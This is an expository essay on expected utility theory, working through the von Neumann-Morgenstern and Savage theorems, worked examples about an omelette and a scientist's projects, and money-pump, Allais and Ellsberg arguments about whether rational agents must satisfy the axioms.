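# Science and decision-making as utility maximisation: how consistent preferences imply an unknown reward function

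## The claim and the terms it uses

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It applies to agents, meaning anything that chooses between courses of action. Its central claim is that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, one can describe its choices as an attempt to get the highest average score on some numerical scale, called the agent's utility function. This function can exist without a designer, and nobody, including the agent, needs to be able to write it down.

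The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives two everyday examples of choice under uncertainty: a biology degree may lead to a well-paid job or to unemployment and debt, and a doctor's appointment may reveal a disease early or turn out to be a waste of money. Philosophers often treat expected utility theory as normative, an account of how people should choose, while classical economists often treat it as descriptive, an account of how they do choose. The mathematics is the same, but people whose choices don't fit the theory are evidence against only the descriptive version.

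### The argument

1. An agent ranks outcomes. It also ranks lotteries, in which each of several outcomes has some probability of coming about.
2. The ranking is consistent. In the best-known version, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that means four axioms: completeness (any two lotteries compare), transitivity (no cycles), continuity (no abrupt reversals when probabilities shift slightly) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone).
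3. A theorem then guarantees a function that gives every outcome a number, such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected number is at least as high. The agent acts as if it maximises the expected value of that function.
4. The theorem puts no limit on which features of an outcome affect its number. The function may therefore be very complex, and unknown.
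5. Under further assumptions about preferences over time, one can spread the number for a whole outcome over the steps that led to it, as rewards. The agent then acts as if it maximises an unknown reward function.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that recruits mathematicians to the field, uses the words "as if" when stating what the theorem establishes. They mean that the agent need not do any calculation internally. The theorem assumes that the agent has a ranking and that the ranking is consistent, and it proves that the function exists. Anyone who disputes the conclusion has to deny one of these assumptions or object to what people infer from the word "maximises".

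### The terms

All the definitions use an example from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. The table lists Savage's six consequences, with scores added here for illustration.

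| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette: 10 | no omelette, five good eggs lost: 0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost: 7.5 | five-egg omelette: 8 |

An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. For a cook who minds washing up, one outcome is a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, but the description can leave out the saucer if the cook doesn't mind. How much detail to include is partly a practical matter. Savage considers treating the entire history of the universe as the object of every decision, but finds this too vague, and thinks small worlds made for the problem at hand are often simpler to work with.

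A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. If one egg in twenty is rotten, breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is a lottery with a 95% chance of a six-egg omelette and a 5% chance of no omelette. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome, which has probability 1.

A *preference relation* is the agent's ranking of outcomes or lotteries, compared in pairs, with ties allowed. The cook prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one and may rank brown and white eggs equally. Ranking two things equally is different from having no ranking of them.

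A *utility function* gives each whole outcome a number, so that the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected numbers. A lottery's expected number is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. With one rotten egg in twenty, the scores in the table give 9.5 for the bowl, 8.9 for the saucer and about 7.5 for throwing the egg away, so a cook with these preferences would use the bowl. With one rotten egg in five, the bowl's expected score falls to 8 and the saucer's is higher, at 8.6. The two are equal at one rotten egg in eight. A cook who switched from the bowl to the saucer at about that point would be acting consistently with the scores, without ever having seen them.

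A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of a process, and the total serves as utility. In the table, dirtying the saucer lowers utility by 1 whether the omelette has six eggs (9 against 10) or five (7 against 8). A reward of −1 for dirtying the saucer, plus 10 for serving a six-egg omelette or 8 for a five-egg one, therefore gives the totals in the table. Preferences do not always divide into separate rewards like this. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the general pattern as a number assigned to each possible experience and an agent that tries to accumulate these numbers.

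A *history* is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions, such as the cook looking at the egg, taking a saucer, cracking the egg and smelling sulphur. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "use the saucer for any egg more than two weeks old". Levine writes a policy as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after history h, which allows for agents that act partly at random.

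These last two terms let the theorem apply to behaviour over time. A policy and a model of how the world responds to actions together determine the probability of every possible course of events. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a lottery whose outcomes are whole courses of events, which is the kind of choice the theorem covers.

Utility in this sense is a number that records a ranking, whatever the ranking is about. It is not the same as pleasure, money or self-interest. Savage's list of things that might figure in a consequence includes money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, equated utility with money for much of their analysis, but they described this as a simplification that let them concentrate on a different problem.

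### A scientist with two projects

The same terms apply to a harder choice than what to eat for breakfast. A scientist wants to explain some phenomenon, and ranks a full explanation above a partial one and a partial one above no result. The scientist has time and money for only one project. The safe project is certain to yield a partial explanation. The risky project has, say, a two in five chance of yielding a full explanation, and otherwise yields no result.

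The ranking of the three outcomes does not determine which project to take. A colleague with the same ranking could choose the other project, because the ranking leaves out how large the step from partial to full is compared with the step from nothing to partial. A utility function has to include this information, which the scientist's choices between lotteries reveal.

The three labels also omit details that the scientist may care about. Suppose the scientist cares whether a rival publishes first, whether the students on the project finish their degrees, and whether the explanation will still stand in ten years. Then "full explanation" covers many different outcomes. The scientist may easily rank these outcomes two at a time and still be unable to list everything that affected the ranking. The history here is roughly what a good laboratory notebook contains, the experiments and readings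 in order. A policy might be to start on the risky project and drop it if the first year shows no signal.

### From Bernoulli to Sutton

Early writers on probability valued a gamble by its expected gain in money. Daniel Bernoulli rejected that rule in a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). In his example, a very poor man obtains a ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability, so the rule values it at 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that the poor man could reasonably sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, the ticket is not worth the same amount to everyone.

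Bernoulli's remedy was to average the utilities of the possible gains instead of the gains themselves. He also proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Under this formula, someone who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 of them on an even bet moves to a position worth √(50 × 150), a little under 87 ducats, and so loses more than 13 by playing a fair game. Someone who owns 200 ducats loses only about 6 on the same bet. Bernoulli knew the formula had exceptions, and described a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 ducats more to buy his freedom and values that sum more than a poorer man would.

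Bernoulli started with a utility function and used it to work out what to choose, while the later theorems derive a function from choices. In 1926, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, used a person's preferences among bets to derive both how strongly the person believes things and how much they value them.

In their 1944 book, the mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern replaced Bernoulli's utility of wealth with an expected utility function over lotteries, which they derived from assumptions about preferences (EconPort, *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*). Their starting point was the immediate sensation of preferring one thing to another. Nobody could yet measure utility well, but they did not see this as an obstacle, noting that precise measurement of heat had come out of its mathematical theory.

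The probabilities in their lotteries are given. Savage's theory of 1954 starts from preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts, as with the sixth egg, and derives both a personal probability for those facts and a utility for the consequences. Savage himself describes the person in the theory as highly idealised. Lengwiler (2008), in *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*, finds the history odd because the earliest statements of the theory were the most powerful, weaker ones followed, and economists took a surprisingly long time to appreciate the theory.

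The most recent link comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that trains agents by scoring what they do. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues quote in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a number received at each step. Later work determined when the hypothesis holds.

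### The appeal of a single framework

The theorem applies to anything whose preferences form a ranking with a certain structure, whether or not it has a brain, language or money, and this generality is much of its appeal. Savage remarks that even animals might be said to continually make decisions under uncertainty, although formal reasoning presumably plays no part in their decisions, little in children's, and less than one might wish in adults'. He adds that economists had already noticed that families, corporations and nations sometimes behave like individual people, so a theory meant for individuals may apply to these groups too, perhaps even better than to individuals. A laboratory dividing a grant between a safe project and a risky one is an example of such a group.

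The range also includes machines. Levine arranges agents on a scale from a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, through a chess engine that plans many moves ahead, to a human being who revises goals over decades. Abel and Ho treat goals as central to both the study of biological intelligence and the design of artificial intelligence. Someone who works across these fields might be able to use one set of definitions instead of five, and results about a foraging animal might also apply to a firm.

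The framework is general because it is neutral about what agents want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative version as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate, so a miser and a philanthropist can both satisfy the axioms. This neutrality also leads critics to suspect that the framework has very little content.

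The argument raises several questions. How do four conditions on a ranking produce numbers, and does rationality require those conditions? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to the idea that the theory covers all rational preferences: infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Abel and Ho observe that a preference relation alone does not determine a reward function, so when can one split the score for a whole outcome into rewards for single steps? To whom is the function unknown, and could enough observation reveal it? If every possible behaviour fits some function, does the claim rule anything out? Does it describe how scientists choose their problems, or does it apply an economist's picture of people where that picture does not belong?

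## How consistent preferences produce a utility function

### Numbering a ranking without risk

A ranking is easy to turn into numbers when there are finitely many outcomes and no risk. The ranking only has to be complete (any two outcomes can be compared) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). Each outcome's number is how many outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. If a scientist ranks a full explanation above a partial one, and a partial one above no result, these outcomes get 3, 2 and 1.

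Transitivity ensures that counting how many options each option is at least as good as gives better options higher numbers. If A is better than B, then A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A gets the higher number. If the agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no numbers could match its preferences. Preferences must also be complete, because any two numbers can be compared, so assigning numbers would rank even a pair that the agent had left unranked. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, calls the general version of this result the fundamental theorem of utility.

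The method extends to infinitely many outcomes if one can put them in a list. In *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture proofs for economics students, Dean adds the outcomes one at a time. Each new outcome either ties with an earlier one and takes the same number, or falls above, below or between earlier ones, where there is always an unused number. Bowling and colleagues assume finitely many possible observations and actions, and histories of finite length. One can therefore list the histories by length, starting with length one, so numbers can represent every complete and transitive ranking of them.

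Some sets are too large to list, and there the method can fail. Suppose that the scientist scores explanations for accuracy and simplicity, that either score can be any real number, and that accuracy always comes first. Simplicity only breaks ties. This is a lexicographic ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. It is complete and transitive, but no numbering matches it. Dean's proof goes as follows:

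1. Suppose that a numbering u exists. At any accuracy level a, an explanation with simplicity 2 beats one with simplicity 1, so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1). There is a gap between the two numbers.
2. At any higher accuracy level b, even the less simple explanation beats both of these, so u(b, 1) is greater than u(a, 2). The gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a.
3. Every real number a therefore has a gap of its own, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction.
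4. That would give every real number its own fraction. But one can list the fractions and cannot list the real numbers, so there are not enough fractions to go round.

In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu found a condition, called continuity, that rules out such cases. It requires that small changes in an outcome never cause a jump in the ranking. If every outcome in a converging sequence is at most as good as some fixed outcome, then so is the limit, and the same holds for "at least as good". The lexicographic ranking violates continuity. Explanations with accuracy 4.9, 4.99, 4.999 and so on, all with simplicity 2, rank below one with accuracy 5 and simplicity 1, but their limit, with accuracy 5 and simplicity 2, ranks above it.

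Debreu's theorem guarantees a numbering for any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of points in the plane, and of points in many more general spaces. Dean's short version of the proof starts by numbering the points whose coordinates are fractions, which is possible because these points can be put in a list. Every other point then gets the smallest number that is at least as large as the numbers of all the fractional points it is at least as good as. Continuity ensures that some fractional points rank between any better point and any worse one, so the better point gets a higher number.

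An agent with lexicographic preferences can still use numbers, but needs more than one per outcome. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that lists of numbers, compared in dictionary order, can describe any transitive ordering of alternatives. The difference between using one number and using a list may be small in practice. Savage points out that rounding the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond leaves finitely many possible lengths, and he regards infinite sets mainly as a way to simplify the mathematics. If the scientist's instruments measure accuracy and simplicity to ten decimal places, each within some range, then one number per outcome can represent the lexicographic ranking.

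### From rankings to lotteries

When there is risk, numbers that only rank outcomes are not enough to choose between the scientist's two projects. Suppose the risky project this time has a 60% chance of a full explanation and otherwise gives no result. If a full explanation scores 3, the safe project's result 2 and no result 1, the risky project averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which is higher than the safe project's 2. Scores of 10, 9 and 1 give the same ranking, but the risky project then averages 6.4, which is lower than the safe project's 9. Only the scientist's preferences between lotteries can determine which scale to use.

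The table gives the precise form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for such preferences. A, B and C are any lotteries, including guaranteed outcomes. A ≿ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that it considers A better, and A ∼ B means that it considers them equally good. The lottery pA + (1−p)C leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C. The formulas follow Bowling and colleagues.

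| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | The comparisons never run in a circle. |
| Independence | For 0 < p < 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between. |

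Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Heads on the first coin yields an apple, heads on the second yields a banana, and tails on either yields chocolate. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because chocolate is equally likely with both.

The theory also assumes, through its notation, that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. For example, a half chance of a ticket with a half chance of winning counts as a quarter chance of winning. An agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates this assumption, unless the suspense is part of the outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that their framework could not express a specific utility of gambling without contradiction.

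Continuity for lotteries rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is worth taking. Suppose the scientist would settle for a partial explanation instead of a full one to avoid any risk of a student's death. A full explanation is better than the partial one if it carries no risk and worse if it carries any, so no mixture of a full explanation and a death is exactly as good as the partial explanation. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* shows that a list of expected utilities, compared in dictionary order, can still represent such preferences. The scientist's list would start with the probability that nobody dies.

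This axiom has to be worded carefully to handle ties. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) writes the theorem out for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In Li's version, whenever A ≿ B ≿ C and A ≻ C, some mixture of A and C must be strictly better than B. But if B is A itself, mixing A with the worse option C would have to improve it, which independence forbids. Only an agent that is indifferent between everything can satisfy Li's axioms as printed. Requiring A ≻ B ≻ C removes the conflict, and so does requiring a mixture that ties with B, as the table's version does.

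### Building the function

The proof of the theorem also shows how to construct the utility function. For finitely many outcomes, the construction has five steps. Li presents them in much the same order, and they work once the continuity axiom is corrected.

1. Find the best and the worst outcome, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite ranking has a top and a bottom. If the two tie, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, and they can all have utility 0.
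2. Use lotteries between these two extremes as a measuring scale. Independence guarantees that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. For example, a 60% chance of it is the same as a three-in-four chance of getting an 80% chance, and otherwise the worst outcome. An 80% chance is better than the worst outcome, so swapping a quarter of it for the worst outcome makes it less attractive.
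3. For each outcome x in between, find the probability at which the agent is indifferent between having x for certain and taking a lottery between the extremes. Continuity guarantees that there is such a probability. There is only one, because any higher probability would make the lottery better than x and any lower one would make it worse. This probability is the utility of x, written u(x).
4. Take any lottery and replace each outcome in it with the equally good lottery between the extremes. By independence, each replacement leaves the whole lottery as good as it was. Only the best and the worst outcome now remain, and the total chance of the best one is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. That sum is the expected utility.
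5. Compare two lotteries by comparing these totals. Each lottery ties with a point on the scale, a higher point is better, and transitivity carries the result back to the original lotteries.

In symbols, if A gives outcome xᵢ with probability aᵢ and B gives it with probability bᵢ, then A ≿ B exactly when Σ aᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ bᵢu(xᵢ). Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies all four axioms.

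The fourth step explains why an average appears in the result. An option's expected utility is the probability of the best outcome in a lottery that the agent finds equally good. Using averages to deal with risk follows from independence, so it needs no separate assumption.

For the scientist, a full explanation has utility 1 and no result has utility 0. To find the utility of a partial explanation, one could offer the scientist a choice between a guaranteed partial explanation and a gamble that yields either a full explanation or no result, and vary the odds. Suppose the scientist takes the partial explanation when the gamble has a 50% chance of success, takes the gamble at 90%, and is indifferent at 70%. The partial explanation then has utility 0.7. Savage suggests testing whether the indifference is real by checking that an arbitrarily small bonus added to either option would settle the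 choice.

The risky project has a 60% chance of a full explanation, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The safe project's is 0.7, so the scientist chooses it. A colleague who ranks the outcomes the same way but has an indifference point of 50% would choose the risky project.

The numbers also determine the ranking of projects the scientist has never considered. Suppose a third project has a 30% chance of a full explanation, a 50% chance of a partial one and a 20% chance of no result. The scientist values a partial explanation as much as a 70% chance of a full one. Replacing the partial explanation with that chance brings the total chance of a full explanation to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, so the project ranks below the safe one and above the risky one.

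The scale can extend beyond the outcomes that anchor it. In Savage's proof, which also covers infinitely many outcomes, the anchors can be any two outcomes that the agent does not rank equally. Suppose the scientist later thinks of something better than a full explanation, such as one that also leads to a cure for a disease. If an even chance of this or no result is exactly as good as a certain full explanation, the new outcome has utility 2, because half of 2 is 1, the utility of a full explanation.

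### What the numbers fix

The choice of 1 and 0 for the extremes was arbitrary. We could also use v = 10 + 20u, which gives a full explanation a utility of 30, a partial one 24 and no result 10.

| | Scale u | Scale v = 10 + 20u |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 0.7 | 24 |
| Third project | 0.65 | 23 |
| Risky project | 0.6 | 22 |

Replacing every utility u with 10 + 20u never changes a choice, because it also multiplies every expected utility by 20 and adds 10, so the order of the options stays the same. This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive number and adds any constant.

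These are also the only changes allowed. Any function that represents the scientist's preferences must give a partial explanation 0.7 times the score of a full explanation plus 0.3 times the score of no result, because the scientist is indifferent between a certain partial explanation and a gamble with those odds. Choosing scores for the two extremes therefore determines the rest. For example, squaring the utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0. The outcomes stay in the same order, but the risky project at 0.6 now beats the safe one at 0.49, so the squared function no longer represents the scientist's preferences.

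Temperature works the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales. For the scientist, the step from no result to a partial explanation is seven-thirds the size of the step from partial to full on either utility scale (0.7 against 0.3, or 14 against 6). The ratio of the scores themselves has no meaning because it changes with the scale. A full explanation scores about 1.43 times as much as a partial explanation on the first scale and 1.25 times as much on the second.

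The theorem does not allow comparisons between people either. The colleague's 0.5 for a partial explanation does not show that the colleague values it less than the scientist does, since each person's scale has its own zero and unit. The theorem also does not show that the ratio of seven to three measures how strongly the scientist feels about each step. The ratio summarises choices between gambles, so a scientist who wants partial explanations very much and a scientist who dislikes taking chances could have the same ratio. Fishburn treats strength of preference separately, by comparing the difference between one pair of alternatives with the difference between another pair.

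### When nobody supplies the probabilities

So far the project's description has included the 60% chance of success. Real projects don't come with such a number. Savage's theorem derives it, along with the utilities, from the agent's ranking of acts. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. For example, the risky project might lead to a full explanation if a suspected signal is real and to no result if it isn't.

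Savage uses seven postulates, P1 to P7. P1 requires the ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. P2 is similar to independence. If two acts have the same consequences whenever the signal is absent, their ranking does not depend on what those shared consequences are. P2 comes from what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it without waiting for the result.

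P3 requires preferences between consequences to stay the same in every state. Savage considers someone who buys a bathing suit instead of a tennis racket before a picnic, but would have bought the racket on learning that the picnic was not near water. He argues that this does not violate P3, because the relevant consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while they swim, rather than simply owning a racket. The buyer's preference between the swim and the beach need not depend on where the picnic is.

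The next two postulates let us infer beliefs from bets. Suppose a person has a brown egg and a white egg, and we want to know which one they think is more likely to be good. We ask them to bet on one egg and offer a dollar if that egg is good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that the choice affects only whether they win the dollar. If they bet on the brown egg, they consider it more likely to be good. P4 requires that they would make the same choice for a different prize, such as a penny. P5 requires only that they prefer some consequence to another, since otherwise no prize would be worth having.

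As *Great Expectations. Part I* explains, P1 to P5 produce an ordering of events from less to more probable, but a unique expected-utility representation also needs P6. P6 requires that one can divide the world into pieces so small that changing what happens in any one of them never reverses a strict preference. Savage suggests doing this with a coin. Suppose the scientist considers all 16 sequences of four tosses equally likely. If the scientist would rather bet on the signal than on any nine sequences, but would rather bet on any ten sequences than on the signal, the signal's probability is between 9/16 and 10/16, or about 56% and 63%. Ten tosses have 1,024 sequences. If the scientist ranks a bet on the signal between bets on 614 and 615 of them, the signal's probability is 60% to within a tenth of a percentage point. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* describes this way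 of narrowing down a probability in general terms. The coin does not have to be fair for P6 to hold, as long as every sequence is unlikely enough.

Once probabilities are defined, each act amounts to a lottery. Savage proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same finite set of consequences with the same probabilities. Independence and the existence of an indifference point then follow from the postulates, and Savage constructs the utility function essentially as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

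*On rereading Savage* (2021) states the full theorem that preferences satisfy P1 to P7 exactly when there are a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function such that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility. "Bounded" means that utilities lie between fixed upper and lower limits, so no consequence is infinitely good or bad. The probabilities are unique only for a particular agent, so a colleague who would bet differently on the signal has a different probability for it and can still satisfy the postulates.

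This result is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it assumes no probabilities, but it requires a richer set of preferences. P6 holds only if there are infinitely many possible states, which is why the coin is useful. Fishburn notes that some axioms in theories of this kind are standards of consistency, while others are assumptions that simplify the structure of the problem. P6 looks more like a simplifying assumption. What follows from these axioms doesn't depend on whether rationality requires any of them.

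### An existence proof

Both theorems derive numbers from preferences. A partial explanation has utility 0.7 because the scientist would exchange it for a 70% chance of a full explanation but not for a smaller chance. The utility describes the scientist's preference for the safe project and isn't the reason for it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which calculating expected values is legitimate. The agent doesn't have to do the calculation, although *On rereading Savage* notes that in practice it is much easier to write down the probabilities and utilities first and work out the preferences from them.

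The theorems don't imply that the function is simple either. With finitely many outcomes, it is a table with one number per outcome. The best outcome gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others can get any number from 0 to 1, because maximising the expected value of any such table satisfies the four axioms. If the outcomes are histories, the table can be enormous. An agent with 10 possible observations and 10 possible actions at each step has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible histories of 20 steps. Some of these tables reduce to a short formula, such as one point for every correct prediction, but most have no description much shorter than the table itself.

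## Whether a rational agent must satisfy the axioms

The theorem covers only agents whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Applying it to scientists, firms or machines requires a reason to think that they satisfy the axioms, or at least that they should. The usual reason, called a money-pump argument, is that an agent who violates an axiom can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) builds one for each of transitivity, independence and completeness, and something close to one for continuity.

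### Transitivity

In Gustafsson's opening example, it is 1955 and an academic is choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in title is worth giving up $500, but also prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in title. The academic starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap. The academic pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and so has A again but $60 less.

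An academic who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this. They would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead back to A with less money. Keeping C is better than that, so they make the first swap, refuse the second, and have paid $20 for a contract that is preferable to A.

Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this scheme, and changes the order of the offers. The academic again holds A. The dean offers to go away for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the academic refuses that too, the dean will offer C in exchange for A. An academic who looks ahead reasons backwards from the last offer:

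1. At the last offer, the academic would take C, which is better than A.
2. Refusing B therefore means getting C. B is better than C, so the academic would take B.
3. Refusing to pay the dean therefore means getting B. The academic would rather have A and be $20 poorer, so the academic pays.

Refusing all three offers would have kept A for free, and this time foresight causes the loss.

The academic could still avoid the loss by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson objects that when the last offer comes, the academic still prefers C to A, so sticking to the plan means choosing the worse option. If making the plan changes the academic's preferences so that A is now preferred to C, the academic has avoided the loss by giving up the cyclic preferences. This reply relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the assumption that whether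 a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. The assumption seems mild here, since the alternative is to turn down something one wants more, but the arguments for the other axioms depend on it more heavily.

Ties are a harder case than cycles. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. One and two lumps are then equally good, two and three are equally good, and three are better than one. This violates transitivity, but the dean's scheme doesn't work, because the drinker has no reason to pay for a swap between equally good cups. Gustafsson's answer is to let chance decide the number of lumps, for example with a die:

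| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Second deal | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Third deal | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

The first deal is as good as the second in two columns and better in the last. The second deal beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first. If the drinker prefers a deal that is never worse and sometimes better, the ties lead to a cycle of preferences that the dean can exploit. The cycle is also absurd because all three deals give the same chance of each number of lumps. The drinker could avoid the problem by noticing that one lump tastes different from three, while two lumps taste the same as three, which is a reason to rank two above one after all.

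### Independence

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets. The table lists the prizes under four options.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
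| Option 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2, because it makes them certain of a million. They also prefer option 4 to option 3, because a 10% chance of winning is almost as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring option 1 to option 2 requires

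u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Preferring option 4 to option 3 requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1), so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

These contradict each other, whatever the utilities are. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under options 1 and 2, and the same under options 3 and 4, so by independence they should not affect either choice. The first eleven tickets offer the same choice in both pairs. Savage at first made the choices that Allais predicted, but reversed one of them after laying out the options in this way.

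In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller hypothetical prizes. In the first choice 82% took the sure thing, in the second 83% took the larger prize, and 61% made both of these choices. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed the experiments in 2022 and concluded that the pattern is fragile and appears mostly with large hypothetical prizes.

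Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends people who make Allais's choices. Under expected utility theory, agents may value prizes however they like but must weight each prize's utility by its probability. Buchak argues that rational agents may also differ in how much they care about a gamble's worst results compared with its best ones. In her theory, each agent has a risk function r as well as a utility function. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst prize plus, for each better prize, the gain in utility over the prize ranked just below it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that better prize.

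For example, let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. Option 1 is worth 1. Option 2 has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. Option 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and option 4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. This agent follows a fixed rule and makes both of Allais's choices, preferring option 1 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3.

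Gustafsson's money pump for independence works on this agent. Suppose the agent holds option 1, and someone offers a swap that will be available only if the ticket is one of the first eleven. The agent would then know only that the ticket is among those eleven, and could exchange the $1 million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. By the agent's rule this gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent would accept. Leaving the offer open therefore turns option 1 into option 2, which the agent considers slightly worse. So the agent pays a small fee to cancel the offer, although it could have kept the full million by refusing the swap later.

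I find this less damaging than the money pump for cyclic preferences, because the agent pays the fee to avoid a risk that it doesn't want to take now but will want to take later. The conflict arises because the agent values the swap differently once tickets 12 to 100 are ruled out. Separability requires the agent to ignore those tickets at that point, but Buchak's agent cares about the gamble as a whole, so assuming separability comes close to assuming independence.

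Daniel Ellsberg found a similar pattern when people don't know the probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. Together the preferences violate Savage's P2, so his theorem assigns these people no probabilities. Gustafsson's argument also covers these preferences, and again relies on separability.

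### Continuity

Gustafsson illustrates a violation of continuity with a person who would like a second candy bar but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get it. This person would pay a fixed amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and the same amount to remove a risk a trillion times smaller. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, because the person does get something for the money, but the seller can make that benefit as small as they like.

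Most people who say that nothing is worth risking their life for will still cross a road to buy candy, so their preferences may be continuous. An agent who really put avoiding death above everything else would find it hard to pursue other goals. Almost every action slightly changes the risk of death, so candy, money and knowledge would matter only when two actions carried exactly the same risk.

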